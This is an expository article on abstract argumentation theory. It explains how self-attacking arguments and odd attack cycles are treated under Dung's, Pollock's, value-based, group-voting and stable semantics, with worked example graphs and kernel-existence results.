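# Odd-length attack cycles and self-defeating arguments across argumentation semantics

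## Arguments, attacks and five small test graphs

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that studies how to reason from conflicting arguments. Most of it builds on a model that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995) proposed in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* for reasoning in which new information can overturn an old conclusion. The model leaves out the content of arguments. It represents each argument as a point in a graph and each objection as an arrow from one point to another. A rule called a *semantics* then picks out the sets of arguments that an agent may accept together. Researchers have proposed many semantics, and the best-known ones give the same answer on any finite graph without cycles. They can give different answers when an argument attacks itself or when several arguments attack one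 another in a ring.

Dung closed his paper with a case of this sort, which he thought his theory might get wrong. Argument A attacks both itself and argument B, and nothing else attacks B. Under Dung's theory, an agent can accept an argument only as part of a set that has no attacks inside it and that attacks every attacker of its members. To be permissible, a set containing B must therefore also contain an attacker of A. The only attacker of A is A itself, and any set containing A has an attack inside it. So no permissible set contains A or B, and the agent accepts neither.

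Dung remarked that one can argue that B should be acceptable, since A defeats itself. He referred readers to the philosopher John Pollock for an analysis and left the problem for later work. The result is puzzling because no agent who follows the theory will ever accept A, whatever further arguments turn up, yet the presence of A prevents B from being accepted. However, B does have an attacker, and the only answer to that attacker is that it defeats itself. The rival semantics disagree about whether this counts as an answer. Thirty years later, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) still describe odd-length cycles as a known challenge for Dung's approach.

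### The definitions

A short quarrel from the start of Dung's paper illustrates most of the vocabulary. Two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it (argument u). The second replies that the first man's government does not recognise his either (v). The first answers that the other government is a terrorist government (w), which, if he is right, justifies withholding recognition. Arguments u and v attack each other, w attacks v, and nothing attacks w.

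An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a relation specifying which argument attacks which. In the quarrel, the arguments are u, v and w, and the attacks are u→v, v→u and w→v.

A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member, itself included. The set {u, w} is conflict-free and {u, v} is not.

A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The set {w} defends u because w attacks v, the only attacker of u. Every set defends w, even the empty set, because w has no attackers.

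A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. The empty set is admissible in every framework. In this one, {u}, {w} and {u, w} are also admissible, but {v} is not, because w attacks v and v does not attack w.

A set is *complete* if it is admissible and contains everything it defends. Only {u, w} qualifies here, because {w} leaves out u, which it defends, and {u} likewise leaves out w. Dung read completeness as the outlook of a confident agent who believes everything he can defend.

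An *extension* is a set of arguments that a given semantics allows an agent to accept. All the semantics in Dung's paper allow exactly one extension in the quarrel, {u, w}, so the first speaker, who also spoke last, wins. In other frameworks, a semantics may allow several extensions or none.

An extension also sorts the arguments outside it. In the scheme that Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, use, an argument is *in* if it belongs to the extension, *out* if some member of the extension attacks it, and *undecided* if neither holds. In the quarrel u and w are in and v is out. For complete extensions the labels obey two conditions:

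- an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out;
- an argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.

These conditions explain Dung's closing example in another way. A attacks itself, so it cannot be in, because its attacker would then have to be out. It cannot be out either, because its attacker would then have to be in. So A is undecided. B, which A attacks, cannot be out because A is not in, and cannot be in because A is not out, so B is undecided too.

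### Even cycles and odd cycles

A *cycle* is a closed chain of attacks, and it is *even* or *odd* depending on how many attacks it contains. Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, compares cycles to dialogues that never end because the parties can keep repeating the same arguments.

The standard example of an even cycle is the Nixon diamond, in which two arguments attack each other. One argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other is that, because he is a Republican, he is not a pacifist. Each argument alone forms an admissible set because it attacks its only attacker. An agent can label the cycle consistently by alternately accepting and rejecting arguments, and can do the same for cycles of four or six arguments.

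A tie leaves open what to do with two good positions. An agent accepts an argument *credulously* if it belongs to at least one extension and *sceptically* if it belongs to every extension (both notions are useful only if there is at least one extension). If a semantics allows both {Quaker} and {Republican}, each argument is credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, thought that only the sceptical attitude was rational for belief. If Smith says it is raining, Jones says it is sunny, and the two are equally reliable, one should believe neither. He treated action separately. Someone with two equally good picnic sites may pick one at random, while a doctor who cannot decide between two diagnoses may do great harm by picking a treatment that way. People can disagree about all this and still agree on which positions are available, and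 in that sense the even cycle is harmless.

With an odd number, the alternation breaks down. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. If we accept a, we must reject b. That leaves c with no attacker, so we accept c, but c attacks a, which we have already accepted. The same conflict arises if we start from b or c. The shortest odd cycle has one member, a *self-attacker*, which is an argument that attacks itself. An example is the liar's case, where the only ground for believing John is his own word and John has said that everything he says is false.

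An attack from outside the cycle can remove the difficulty. If we add an unattacked argument z that attacks b, then b is out, so c is in, so a is out, and every argument has a settled label. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, describes self-defeat as "cancelled" when an outside argument defeats a step in the loop. The term *self-defeating argument* therefore covers both self-attackers and members of an odd cycle that no outside argument has broken. When z is absent, all three members of the ring are self-defeating in this sense, although none attacks itself.

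### Five graphs

Five small frameworks bring out where the main semantics differ.

| Name | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Graph 1 (a self-attacker and its target) | a→a, a→b |
| Graph 2 (three witnesses) | a→b, b→c, c→a, b→s |
| Graph 2, four-witness variant | a→b, b→c, c→x, x→a, b→s |
| Graph 3 (a cycle above a tie) | a→b, b→c, c→a, c→p, p→q, q→p |
| Graph 4 (a cycle with a common target) | a→b, b→c, c→a, a→d, b→d, c→d, d→e |
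| Graph 5 (a tie with a self-attacker) | a→b, b→a, b→c, c→c |

Graph 1 is Dung's closing example, written in lowercase letters. It is the simplest of the five, and any account of self-defeat has to start with what happens to b.

The story behind Graph 2 comes from Bench-Capon's *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*. Robin says that what Mary says is false, Mary says the same of John, and John says the same of Robin. Argument a is that Mary's statement is false because Robin says so; b is that John's is false because Mary says so; c is that Robin's is false because John says so. Each argument discredits the witness the next one relies on, so a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Argument s, on an unrelated subject, is that John was born in Colchester, because John says so. Since b casts doubt on John's word, it attacks s as well as c. Both c and s rest on John's word and have b as their only attacker,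 and they differ only in that c attacks a while s attacks nothing. Bench-Capon holds that c and s must have the same status, and anyone who wants to accept s without c has to say why that difference matters. In the four-witness variant, John instead says that what Ann says is false, and Ann says the same of Robin, but b is still the only attacker of s.

In Graph 3 the argument of interest, q, is further from the cycle. Baroni and Giacomin drew this graph in *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation* as a variation on an example of conflicting witnesses that they credit to Pollock. The same three witnesses discredit one another. Argument p draws a conclusion from Robin's word, so c attacks it, and q draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose q rests on the word of Lesley, a bystander from a similar example by Bench-Capon, whom none of the three witnesses mentions. Only p attacks q, and q can defend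 itself against p without help. But if the cycle weakens p, q may benefit, and the benefit may depend on how many witnesses are in the cycle. Baroni and Giacomin therefore drew a second version with four members in the cycle.

Graph 4 takes a figure from Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin (2011), *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, in which all three members of a cycle attack d, and adds an argument e, which d attacks. Suppose that each witness, besides denouncing the next, says that a maintenance log is a forgery. Argument d is that the thermometer is broken, because the log lists it as broken, and e is that it is thirty degrees outside, because the thermometer shows thirty. If two tied arguments attacked d instead, d would lose whichever of them won, and Baroni and Giacomin conclude that the argument d attacks should then be justified. Graph 4 tests whether the same reasoning works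 when d's attackers are three arguments in a cycle, with no way to settle which of them wins.

In Graph 5, the last graph, arguments a and b attack each other. Let a be the argument that John spoke, because Mary heard him, and b the argument that he said nothing, because the recording is silent. Argument c is the self-attacking liar's argument from before. It presupposes that John said something, so b attacks it too. If an agent accepts b, both a and c are out. Accepting a settles the tie equally well, but then c is neither in nor out, because it attacks itself and no accepted argument attacks it. Graph 5 therefore shows whether a semantics lets c affect the choice between a and b, even though c attacks neither of them. Baroni and colleagues use a longer version, with a three-member cycle in place of the self-attacker.

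The stories are meant to help, but they can also mislead. Bench-Capon argues that the relevant intuitions are about concrete arguments, and that people go wrong when they rely on intuitions about arrows alone. A semantics, however, takes only the graph as input, so it must give the same verdict on any two stories that share a graph. A persuasive story for one verdict is therefore weak evidence until someone has looked for a persuasive story with the same graph that supports the opposite verdict.

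### Three questions for every semantics

Under any semantics whose extensions are conflict-free, an agent cannot accept a self-attacking argument a, because {a} already contains an attack. In a cycle of three, {a} is conflict-free but has no defence against c, since only b attacks c, and a attacks b. A semantics that relaxes the demand for defence can therefore accept one of the three witnesses while still excluding the liar. A good treatment of Graph 1 therefore need not carry over to Graph 2, although both contain an odd cycle.

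Dung's worry about B was whether a member of the cycle can still block what it attacks. Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeat helps to state the problem. An argument defeated by an undefeated argument is defeated outright and loses all power over others. An argument caught in a tie is only provisionally defeated. It would be unreasonable to accept it, but it is still "infectious" and can prevent us from accepting an argument it attacks. This corresponds to the difference between out and undecided. For ties the idea is easy to defend. If Smith and Jones contradict each other and Smith's report also tells against a third claim, a careful person will hesitate over that claim, because Smith may be right. This justification does not apply to a self-attacker, which no agent could accept, so a different reason is needed for letting it block other arguments. Bench-Capon offers one in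 the liar's case. If the liar also tells us that he was born in Colchester, Bench-Capon says, it would be odd to accept this because he has also declared everything he says to be false and we cannot accept that declaration. Some of the example's force comes from its content, since both arguments rely on John's word. The arrows of Graph 1 would be the same if b had nothing to do with John's honesty.

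*Does the number of members matter?* The test compares Graph 2 with its four-witness variant, or Graph 3 with the version that has a longer cycle. Baroni and Giacomin think the number of witnesses should be irrelevant. *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* (2012) quotes a general form of the principle from Baroni and his co-authors, that the length of such a cycle "should not affect the justification states" of an argument. Bench-Capon disagrees and wants a semantics to distinguish even cycles from odd ones. He regards even cycles as dilemmas, in which one may choose either side, and odd cycles as paradoxes, in which every attempt to choose undoes itself. With four witnesses, one can coherently believe either Robin and John or Mary and Ann, but three witnesses can't be divided this way. He allows that his intuitions come mostly from legal argument, where a question has to be resolved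 for one party or the other, and that people who work in other domains may reasonably have different ones.

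## How reasons come to defeat themselves or form a cycle

Bench-Capon's allowance for other domains matters because the same arrow can represent a doubt about a witness, a clash between conclusions, a statement that another sentence is false, or a competing good. Any of these can produce self-attackers or odd cycles, and how an agent should treat the arguments they attack may depend on what the arrows represent.

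### Arguments that undermine themselves

Pollock's theory is about reasons that create a presumption, which later information can remove. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Pollock distinguishes two ways of attacking this inference. A *rebutting* attack is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as a reliable friend's report that the object is white. An *undercutting* attack breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. If the object is lit by red lamps, which can make things of other colors look red, its appearance is no longer evidence that it is red, although it may still be red.

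Rebutting and undercutting attacks tend to produce different graphs. Equally strong arguments with opposite conclusions rebut each other, so the attack is mutual. If three arguments all rebut one another, an agent can accept any one of them, because that one attacks the other two. An undercutting attack usually runs one way. For example, the lamps give us reason to distrust how the object looks, without its look giving us any reason to doubt the lamps. If no labelling can mark each argument in a ring of three as accepted or rejected, some of the attacks must be one-way. In Pollock's three-member ring, Jones, Smith and Robertson each call the next unreliable, so all the attacks are undercutting.

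An argument is self-defeating in Pollock's sense if some of its steps attack others. In *Self-Defeating Arguments* (1991), Pollock gives an example to show how common such arguments are, having once thought them a technical curiosity. A newspaper reports a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so presumably it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. But if every ticket loses, the lottery is not the one the newspaper described, so the argument's conclusion contradicts the report it started from. If this argument were enough to keep the report in doubt, nobody could learn about a lottery from a newspaper.

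Pollock's 1991 theory evaluates arguments in rounds. Every argument starts in. In each later round, an argument is in unless an argument that was in during the previous round attacks it, and an agent accepts the arguments that eventually stay in. Two arguments that attack each other go in and out together forever, so the agent accepts neither. A self-attacking argument would also alternate, and so would its targets. To prevent this, Pollock keeps self-defeating arguments out in every round. In Graph 1, a is then always out and b is always in, so the agent accepts b, the verdict Dung thought one could argue for. The rule doesn't apply to the three witnesses of Graph 2, since none of them attacks himself, so they and s still alternate.

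Pollock also found a case in which accepting b looks wrong. Robert says the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so it looks pink, and so presumably it is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, so his word is no evidence of how this one looks. Let a be the whole argument and b the opening part, from Robert's statement to the conclusion that the elephant looks pink. Then a attacks b, and it attacks itself because it contains b. This is Graph 1, apart from the intermediate conclusion that the elephant is pink. An agent that rejects a but accepts b believes the elephant looks pink because Robert says so, even though Robert is probably unreliable if it does look pink. Pollock thinks that belief is unreasonable.

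In 1991 Pollock dealt with the elephant by adding another kind of attack, but by 1994 he had given up such repairs. He now considered every consistent way of labelling the steps as defeated or undefeated, and accepted only what is undefeated in all of them. In the lottery, if all the other tickets lose, the remaining one must win, so each labelling rejects at least one claim that a particular ticket will lose. The long argument needs all million claims, so it is defeated in every labelling and the newspaper report is still accepted. The elephant has no consistent labelling. If b is undefeated, so is a, which then defeats b. If b is defeated, so is a, and nothing is left to defeat b. Pollock therefore allowed a labelling to leave steps unlabelled where this is unavoidable, and the agent accepts neither a nor b. Both examples contain an argument that attacks its own starting point, but the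 outcomes differ because the lottery supplies further arguments against the long one. A semantics can tell the two cases apart only if the graph includes those further arguments.

Leaving some steps unlabelled causes another difficulty. Under Pollock's new definition, a step is defeated outright if no labelling lets it stand, and it should then have no effect on other steps. The three witnesses' attacks on one another are all defeated outright in this sense. Yet Smith's report that it is raining, whose only threat is the attack on his reliability, still gets no label, and the agent cannot accept it. Pollock wanted a cycle of three to behave like a cycle of four, and the rain report does get the same verdict in both. But the steps in the cycle of four are only provisionally defeated, which explains why they can still prevent the agent from accepting the report. The definition offers no such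 explanation for the cycle of three.

The same structure appears in philosophy. According to conciliatory views of disagreement, one should become less confident in a belief when an equally competent person disagrees. If the disagreement is about whether such a view is correct, anyone who follows the view has a reason to doubt it, and therefore to doubt that reason as well. In *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, Knoks (2023) uses a formal model that draws on abstract argumentation to defend these views against the charge that they give inconsistent advice.

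### Arguments from contradictory premises

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose Ann says that the museum is open and Ben says that it is closed. Ann's claim implies that the museum is open or no train leaves at nine. Together with Ben's claim, this implies that no train leaves at nine. That conclusion contradicts the timetable, which lists a train at nine and has nothing to do with the museum.

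Systems of structured argumentation, which build arguments from premises and rules, can produce many such arguments. ASPIC+, one of the best known, has *defeasible* rules for presumptions and *strict* rules for steps that allow no exceptions. If the strict rules include all of classical logic, any two presumptive arguments with opposite conclusions combine into an argument against anything. Ann's argument m and Ben's argument n attack each other, each also attacks the combined argument d, and d attacks the timetable argument t. An agent that leaves m and n undecided must therefore leave d and t undecided too. Combining m and n to conclude that the museum is closed also creates a self-attacker, because the resulting argument attacks the part of itself that came from Ann.

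Pollock's 1991 rule discards d because its steps attack one another. His 1994 account gives the same result because d is out and t is in whether the agent sides with Ann or with Ben. But suppose Ann and Ben each add that their own word is worthless. Each of these remarks attacks both itself and the speaker's claim about the museum. No labelling can then settle m or n, so d stays undecided and the timetable is in doubt again.

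Deleting the offending arguments is risky because some arguments from conflicting material help keep an agent's conclusions consistent. Caminada and Amgoud require that the conclusions an agent accepts be consistent and include everything that strictly follows from them. If three claims cannot all be true but any two can, the argument from two of them against the third stops an agent from accepting all three, and a careless deletion could remove it. Wu and Podlaszewski proposed discarding any argument whose own intermediate conclusions are jointly inconsistent. That works when all arguments are equally strong, but when some outrank others, an agent can still accept inconsistent conclusions.

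Grooters and Prakken still called the problem unsolved in *Combining Paraconsistent Logic with Argumentation*. Two years later, in *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2016), they offered a solution in a variant called ASPIC\*, which forbids strict rules with inconsistent premises and one strict step directly after another. The museum example shows why both bans are necessary. The step from "open" to "open or no train" has a consistent premise. The next step uses "open or no train" and "closed", which are also consistent with each other. Checking each step for consistency would therefore allow the argument. Without chaining, the reasoner has to go from "open" and "closed" to "no train" in a single step, which the check rejects because its premises are inconsistent.

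Nobody thinks that Ann and Ben's disagreement should affect the timetable, so these cases seem to favour a semantics that disregards defective attackers. However, they support it only to the extent that defective arguments remain after the construction stage, and ASPIC\* keeps the defective argument out of the graph.

### Sentences that call one another false

The liar paradox concerns a sentence that says it is false. If it is true it is false, and if it is false it is true. *Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks, Modal Logic and Semantic Paradoxes* (Proietti, Grossi and colleagues, 2019) builds on a method for drawing sentences that call themselves or each other false as attack graphs. If sentence a says that b is false, b attacks a, because a cannot be true if b is. If a sentence calls several others false, each of them attacks it. *In* means true, *out* means false, and the liar attacks itself.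 A group of sentences is paradoxical exactly when no extension of its graph makes every argument either in or out.

Some paradoxes also need sentences that call others true. Suppose one side of a card, a, reads "the sentence on the other side is true" and the other side, b, reads "the sentence on the other side is false". To represent a using only attacks, we add an intermediate argument, d, which says that b is false, and let a say that d is false. Then a attacks b, b attacks d, and d attacks a, which is the same cycle as in the example of the three witnesses. Every "true" in a cycle of sentences adds two attacks and every "false" adds one, so the cycle of attacks is odd exactly when the number of "false" claims is odd. The cycle's length depends partly on how the sentences are written down, but whether it is odd does not. Bench-Capon's comparison of odd cycles with paradoxes therefore rests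 on more than a resemblance between stories. Proietti and colleagues also include Yablo's paradox, an infinite list in which each sentence says that all the later ones are false. It has no consistent assignment of truth values and no cycle, so a paradox requires a cycle only in finite graphs.

Read this way, sentence a in Graph 1 is the liar, and b says that a is false. If the liar is neither true nor false, b is not true, and leaving both undecided seems right. But suppose b says only that a is *not true*. A sentence without a truth value is not true, so b now seems correct. The dispute over Graph 1 is partly about whether an attack on b means that b needs its attacker to be rejected, or only that b needs its attacker not to be accepted. On the weaker reading, if a also says of itself only that it is not true, then a and b say the same thing about the same sentence, and we need to explain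 why b is acceptable and a is not.

### Reasons that serve different values

In arguments about what to do, a sound attack may still fail to persuade. Suppose one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality and another opposes it to reward enterprise. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), points out that either can accept the other's reason and still put their own first. He therefore assigns each argument a value it promotes and gives each *audience* a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, even if the two arguments share a value or the audience has no preference between their values.

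Consider a hospital with one free bed and a ring of three arguments, a→b→c→a:

- a (life): the hospital should make an exception for a dying patient and open any files it needs.
- b (privacy): nobody may check who has waited longest, because the files are private.
- c (fairness): the hospital should make no exceptions, because others have waited longer.

Under the order life, privacy, fairness, the attack from c on a fails. Nothing else attacks a, so a is in, b is out and c is in. Under the order privacy, fairness, life, the attack from a on b fails instead, so b is in, c is out and a is in. All six orders give a definite answer:

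| Order of values, highest first | Attacks that fail | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| life, privacy, fairness | c→a | a, c |
| life, fairness, privacy | b→c, c→a | a, c |
| privacy, life, fairness | a→b, c→a | a, b |
| privacy, fairness, life | a→b | a, b |
| fairness, life, privacy | b→c | b, c |
| fairness, privacy, life | a→b, b→c | b, c |

In this ring, the highest-ranked value determines which arguments are accepted. The argument that promotes it is in, the argument it attacks is out, and the third is in. Each accepted pair contains an attack from the original graph, so the pair is conflict-free only relative to the audience's ranking of values. Someone who puts privacy first and accepts a and b makes the exception but leaves the files closed. Someone who puts life first accepts that others have waited longer but still makes the exception. No argument is in under every ranking, so people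 with different priorities can reasonably disagree about all three.

Bench-Capon proves that when three arguments attack one another in a ring and appeal to only two values, every audience, however it ranks the values, accepts the argument whose value differs from the other two. In his larger example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Four arguments in a ring of five appeal to life, including Hal's need and the danger to Carla. The fifth, that Hal must compensate Carla for what he took, appeals to property. An audience that ranks property first accepts the fifth argument because the attack on it fails. An audience that ranks life first also accepts it, because the fifth argument's own attack fails and the remaining attacks around the ring leave its attacker rejected.

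If all the arguments in a cycle promote the same value, every attack succeeds under every ranking of values and the cycle remains. Writers on value-based argumentation usually exclude this case. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) rules out cycles within a single value by definition. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Special Issue on Formal Argumentation* (2021), do not allow self-attacking arguments. They also prove that, without single-value cycles, each audience has exactly one largest admissible set, which is not empty.

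That guarantee does not cover most of the cases in this section. To prevent wishful thinking, Atkinson and Bench-Capon usually assign arguments about facts the value *truth*, which every audience must rank first. The examples of the three witnesses, the elephant and the museum are all about facts. Their arguments share the same value, so ranking values cannot resolve the conflicts between them, and the semantics has to do so instead. Values can break a cycle when the agent is choosing what to do and the reasons in the cycle promote different values.

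### Groups that pool their preferences

*Breaking the Cycle* (Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group can break cycles together. Each member ranks all the arguments that lie on cycles, and a voting rule merges these rankings into one. The group then deletes every attack within a cycle unless it runs from a higher-ranked argument to a lower-ranked one. With the cycles gone, the group accepts the unattacked arguments and whatever they defend, directly or through other accepted arguments. Müller and colleagues ask for two modest guarantees: the group should accept any argument that every member would accept alone, and reject any that every member would reject.

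Most familiar voting rules fail both. Their proof yields an example that a town council might face. Three councillors want to limit traffic on a damaged bridge. Proposals x, y and z would close it at night, at weekends or to lorries, and k would close it completely for a month. Each partial closure conflicts with k, and k with each of them. Argument p says that the town needs its old ferry, because there will be no other way across. All three partial closures attack p, and p attacks q, the argument for selling the ferry. The councillors' rankings are:

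- first councillor: x, k, y, z
- second councillor: y, k, x, z
- third councillor: z, k, x, y

Each councillor ranks some partial closure above k, so each rejects both k and p and would sell the ferry. But k beats every partial closure by two votes to one, so any rule that ranks such a pairwise winner first (a *Condorcet method*) must choose k. The council then closes the bridge, accepts p and keeps the ferry, although all three councillors wanted to sell it.

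Müller and colleagues show that every Condorcet method fails in this way once there are at least three members and four arguments on cycles, except possibly when there are exactly four of each. Rules that award points by position, such as the Borda count, also fail with four or more arguments for some group sizes. With three arguments on cycles, a plurality vote with ties broken by one fixed member's ranking meets both demands. A group can therefore settle a single ring of three, whereas the bridge example contains only two-member cycles, which shows that the failure does not depend on odd length. Rules that adopt one member's whole ranking always meet both demands. These include dictatorship and the rule that picks the member whose ranking is closest on average to everyone's.

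None of this handles self-attackers sensibly. Bench-Capon's condition for a successful attack would leave a self-attack in place, since no argument's value ranks above itself. Müller and colleagues' condition deletes it, because the attacker has to rank strictly above its target. In Graph 1, their procedure removes a's attack on itself but keeps its attack on b, which lies outside the cycle. The group then accepts a, the self-defeating argument, and rejects b, whatever its members prefer.

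## Stable semantics: when no position is available

A ranking of values or arguments breaks a cycle by removing some of its attacks. When every argument concerns a matter of fact, all the attacks remain, and the agent needs a semantics to determine which arguments it may accept. Stable semantics, the most demanding in Dung's paper, requires the agent to take a position on every argument. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so each argument is either in or out. Baroni and colleagues compare this to the saying "you're either with us or against us".

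Dung gives an equivalent, easier test, under which a set is stable exactly when it consists of all the arguments it does not attack. In the quarrel about the two governments, {u, w} attacks only v, so it passes. In the Nixon diamond, each of the two arguments passes alone. The empty set attacks nothing, so it fails in any framework with at least one argument, and an agent who follows stable semantics cannot fall back on accepting nothing. Every stable extension is admissible, even though the definition does not mention defence, because any attacker of a member lies outside the set and the set attacks everything outside it.

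### Why an unattacked odd cycle has no stable extension

Suppose that a ring a1→a2→…→an→a1, in which each argument's only attacker is the one before it, has a stable extension. If an argument is in the extension, the next one is out, because the extension attacks it. If an argument is out, the next one is in, because its only attacker is not in the extension and a stable extension contains everything it does not attack. The label therefore switches at every step, and has switched n times on returning to a1. If n is even, a1 gets its original label back, and the ring has two stable labellings, one for each choice of label for a1. If n is odd, a1 gets the opposite label, which is a contradiction, so the ring has no stable extension. A self-attacking argument is the case n = 1.

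This proof uses only the attacks on members of the ring, so it applies to every framework that contains such a ring, no matter how large the rest of the framework is or what the ring attacks.

Further attacks on the ring can change the result. If an unattacked argument c attacks a2 in a ring of three, the only stable extension is {c, a3}. The neighbours a1 and a2 are now both out, so the labels no longer have to alternate. An extra attack between members can also produce a stable extension. If Mary calls both John and Robin liars in Graph 2, then b attacks a, c and s, and {b} is a stable extension in which the agent believes only Mary.

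### What the agent loses

If there are no extensions, every argument trivially belongs to all of them and so counts as sceptically accepted, even when it attacks another such argument. An agent who applies the definition literally would accept every argument sceptically and none credulously. Adding a rule that treats this case as a failure would still leave the agent with no answer to any question.

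The failure also spreads to matters unrelated to the cycle. Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne, in *Semi-Stable Semantics*, imagine a medical system that reasons about two patients with nothing in common. Suppose one patient's file contains a note that discredits itself, the other's contains a clear test result, and no argument in either file attacks an argument in the other. Under stable semantics the system has no position on the second patient, because no conflict-free set attacks the self-attacking note in the first patient's file.

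Two conditions rule this out. *Non-interference* concerns frameworks made of two unconnected parts. Restricting the extensions of the whole to one part's arguments should give the same sets as evaluating that part alone. *Crash resistance* is usually weaker. It forbids *contaminating* information, which gives the same outcome whatever unrelated information we add to it. A single self-attacker is contaminating under stable semantics because there are never any extensions, whatever unrelated arguments we add. Contradictions have the same effect in classical logic.

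Caminada and his co-authors prove that non-interference implies crash resistance in any formalism where different information about a subject can lead to different conclusions. If contaminating information existed, adding it to two bodies of information about another subject that support different conclusions would give the same outcome for both. At least one would then have lost its original conclusions, which non-interference forbids. The converse does not hold, and they cite OSCAR, Pollock's reasoning system, as crash-resistant but open to interference. Researchers still test new systems against both conditions. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026), for example, derives the same implication for a relative of ASPIC+.

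### How a self-attacker settles a tie

If some acceptable argument attacks the self-attacker, a stable extension may exist, but the self-attacker can still affect the agent's other beliefs. In Graph 5, Mary's report that John spoke (a) and the silent recording (b) attack each other, and b also attacks the liar's self-attacking argument (c). No conflict-free set contains c, so a stable extension must attack it, which only b can do. Since b also attacks a, {b} is the only stable extension.

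The agent must therefore conclude that John said nothing. Without c, stable semantics would allow {a} as well as {b}. Adding c gives the agent no new reason to trust the recording or to distrust Mary's hearing, and c attacks neither argument. The agent accepts b only because some accepted argument must attack c. The problem remains if a three-argument cycle, c→d→e→c, replaces the self-attacker, because {b, d} is then the only stable extension.

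Because an attack connects b to c, the relevant condition here is *directionality* rather than non-interference. Under directionality, if no outside argument attacks a group, then what an agent may accept within the group should not depend on the arguments outside it. Here a and b form such a group, but adding c changes what the agent may accept within it. *Rediscovering Argumentation Principles Utilizing Collective Attacks* (2022) notes that directionality implies non-interference, so a semantics that fails non-interference also fails directionality. Graph 5 shows that stable semantics can fail directionality even when a stable extension exists.

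### When a stable extension exists

Mathematicians studied the same problem long before Dung. A *kernel* of a directed graph is a set of points with no arrows between them such that every point outside has an arrow into the set. If we reverse all the attacks in a framework, its stable extensions are the kernels of the resulting graph, and reversing arrows does not change the length of any cycle. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) gives the main results for finite graphs:

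- A graph with no cycles has exactly one kernel (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944).
- A graph with no odd cycles has at least one kernel (Richardson, 1946).
- A graph with no even cycles has at most one kernel.

Odd cycles can therefore leave an agent with no position, while even cycles can leave it with several. Richardson's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the ring with an outside attacker shows. Later work has weakened the condition, and *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) allows odd cycles with suitable extra arrows between their members.

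Dung's own condition also covers infinite frameworks. B *indirectly attacks* A if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from B to A, and *indirectly defends* A if a chain with an even number does. If B does both, it is *controversial* with respect to A. A framework is *limited controversial* if it has no infinite sequence of arguments, repetitions allowed, in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. Every limited controversial framework has a stable extension.

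In his proof, Dung starts from a largest admissible set and supposes that it leaves some arguments undecided. By limited controversy, we can pick an undecided argument A with respect to which no undecided argument is controversial. To accept A, the agent needs arguments that attack A's attackers, then arguments that defend those, and so on. Each added argument leads to A by an even chain. If one of them attacked another, it would also lead to A by an odd chain, making it controversial with respect to A. The added arguments therefore don't conflict, and the agent could accept them along with the original set. This contradicts the assumption that the set was largest.

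In a finite framework this condition is the same as Richardson's. A member of an odd cycle is controversial with respect to itself, because going round the cycle once gives an odd chain and going round twice gives an even one. In an infinite framework Dung's condition rules out more. Yablo's list, where each sentence attacks all the earlier ones, has no cycles but is not limited controversial. If the sentences are numbered from 0, sentence 2 attacks sentence 0 directly but also defends it by attacking sentence 1, which attacks sentence 0. Sentence 2 is therefore controversial with respect to sentence 0. Sentence 4 is controversial with respect to sentence 2 in the same way, and the sequence never ends.

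*When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) looks for conditions that tolerate more odd cycles while ensuring that every preferred extension, meaning every maximal admissible set, is stable. Since preferred extensions always exist, this agreement guarantees a stable extension. Verifying it requires showing that every admissible set that leaves something undecided can be extended to a larger admissible set. This two-layered search makes the problem Π₂ᵖ-complete in finite frameworks. No polynomial-time method can solve it in general unless the polynomial hierarchy, a standard series of complexity classes, collapses. Conditions that can be checked directly on the graph are therefore useful even if they miss some cases.

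Several of these conditions concern mutual attacks. In a finite framework the two semantics agree if every odd cycle contains at least two mutual attacks, a result that goes back to the graph theorist Pierre Duchet. Three arguments that all rebut one another meet this condition, and each forms a stable extension on its own. The semantics also agree if no argument attacks itself and every cycle contains a mutual attack. Zhang and Liu state this second condition as the absence of even cycles made only of one-way attacks, but they let a cycle repeat arguments, so following a ring of three one-way attacks twice counts as an even cycle of six. The three witnesses meet the second condition once Mary also denounces Robin.

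Another of their conditions disregards redundant attackers. Suppose two arguments attack the same target, and every argument that attacks the first also attacks the second. Any set that defeats the first then also defeats the second, so we can ignore the second's attack on the target when looking for troublesome cycles. In the ring with an outside attacker, both c and a1 attack a2. Nothing attacks c, while a3 attacks a1, so the condition holds trivially and we can ignore a1's attack on a2, which leaves no cycle. If this pruning leaves no self-attackers and no one-way cycles, the two semantics agree.

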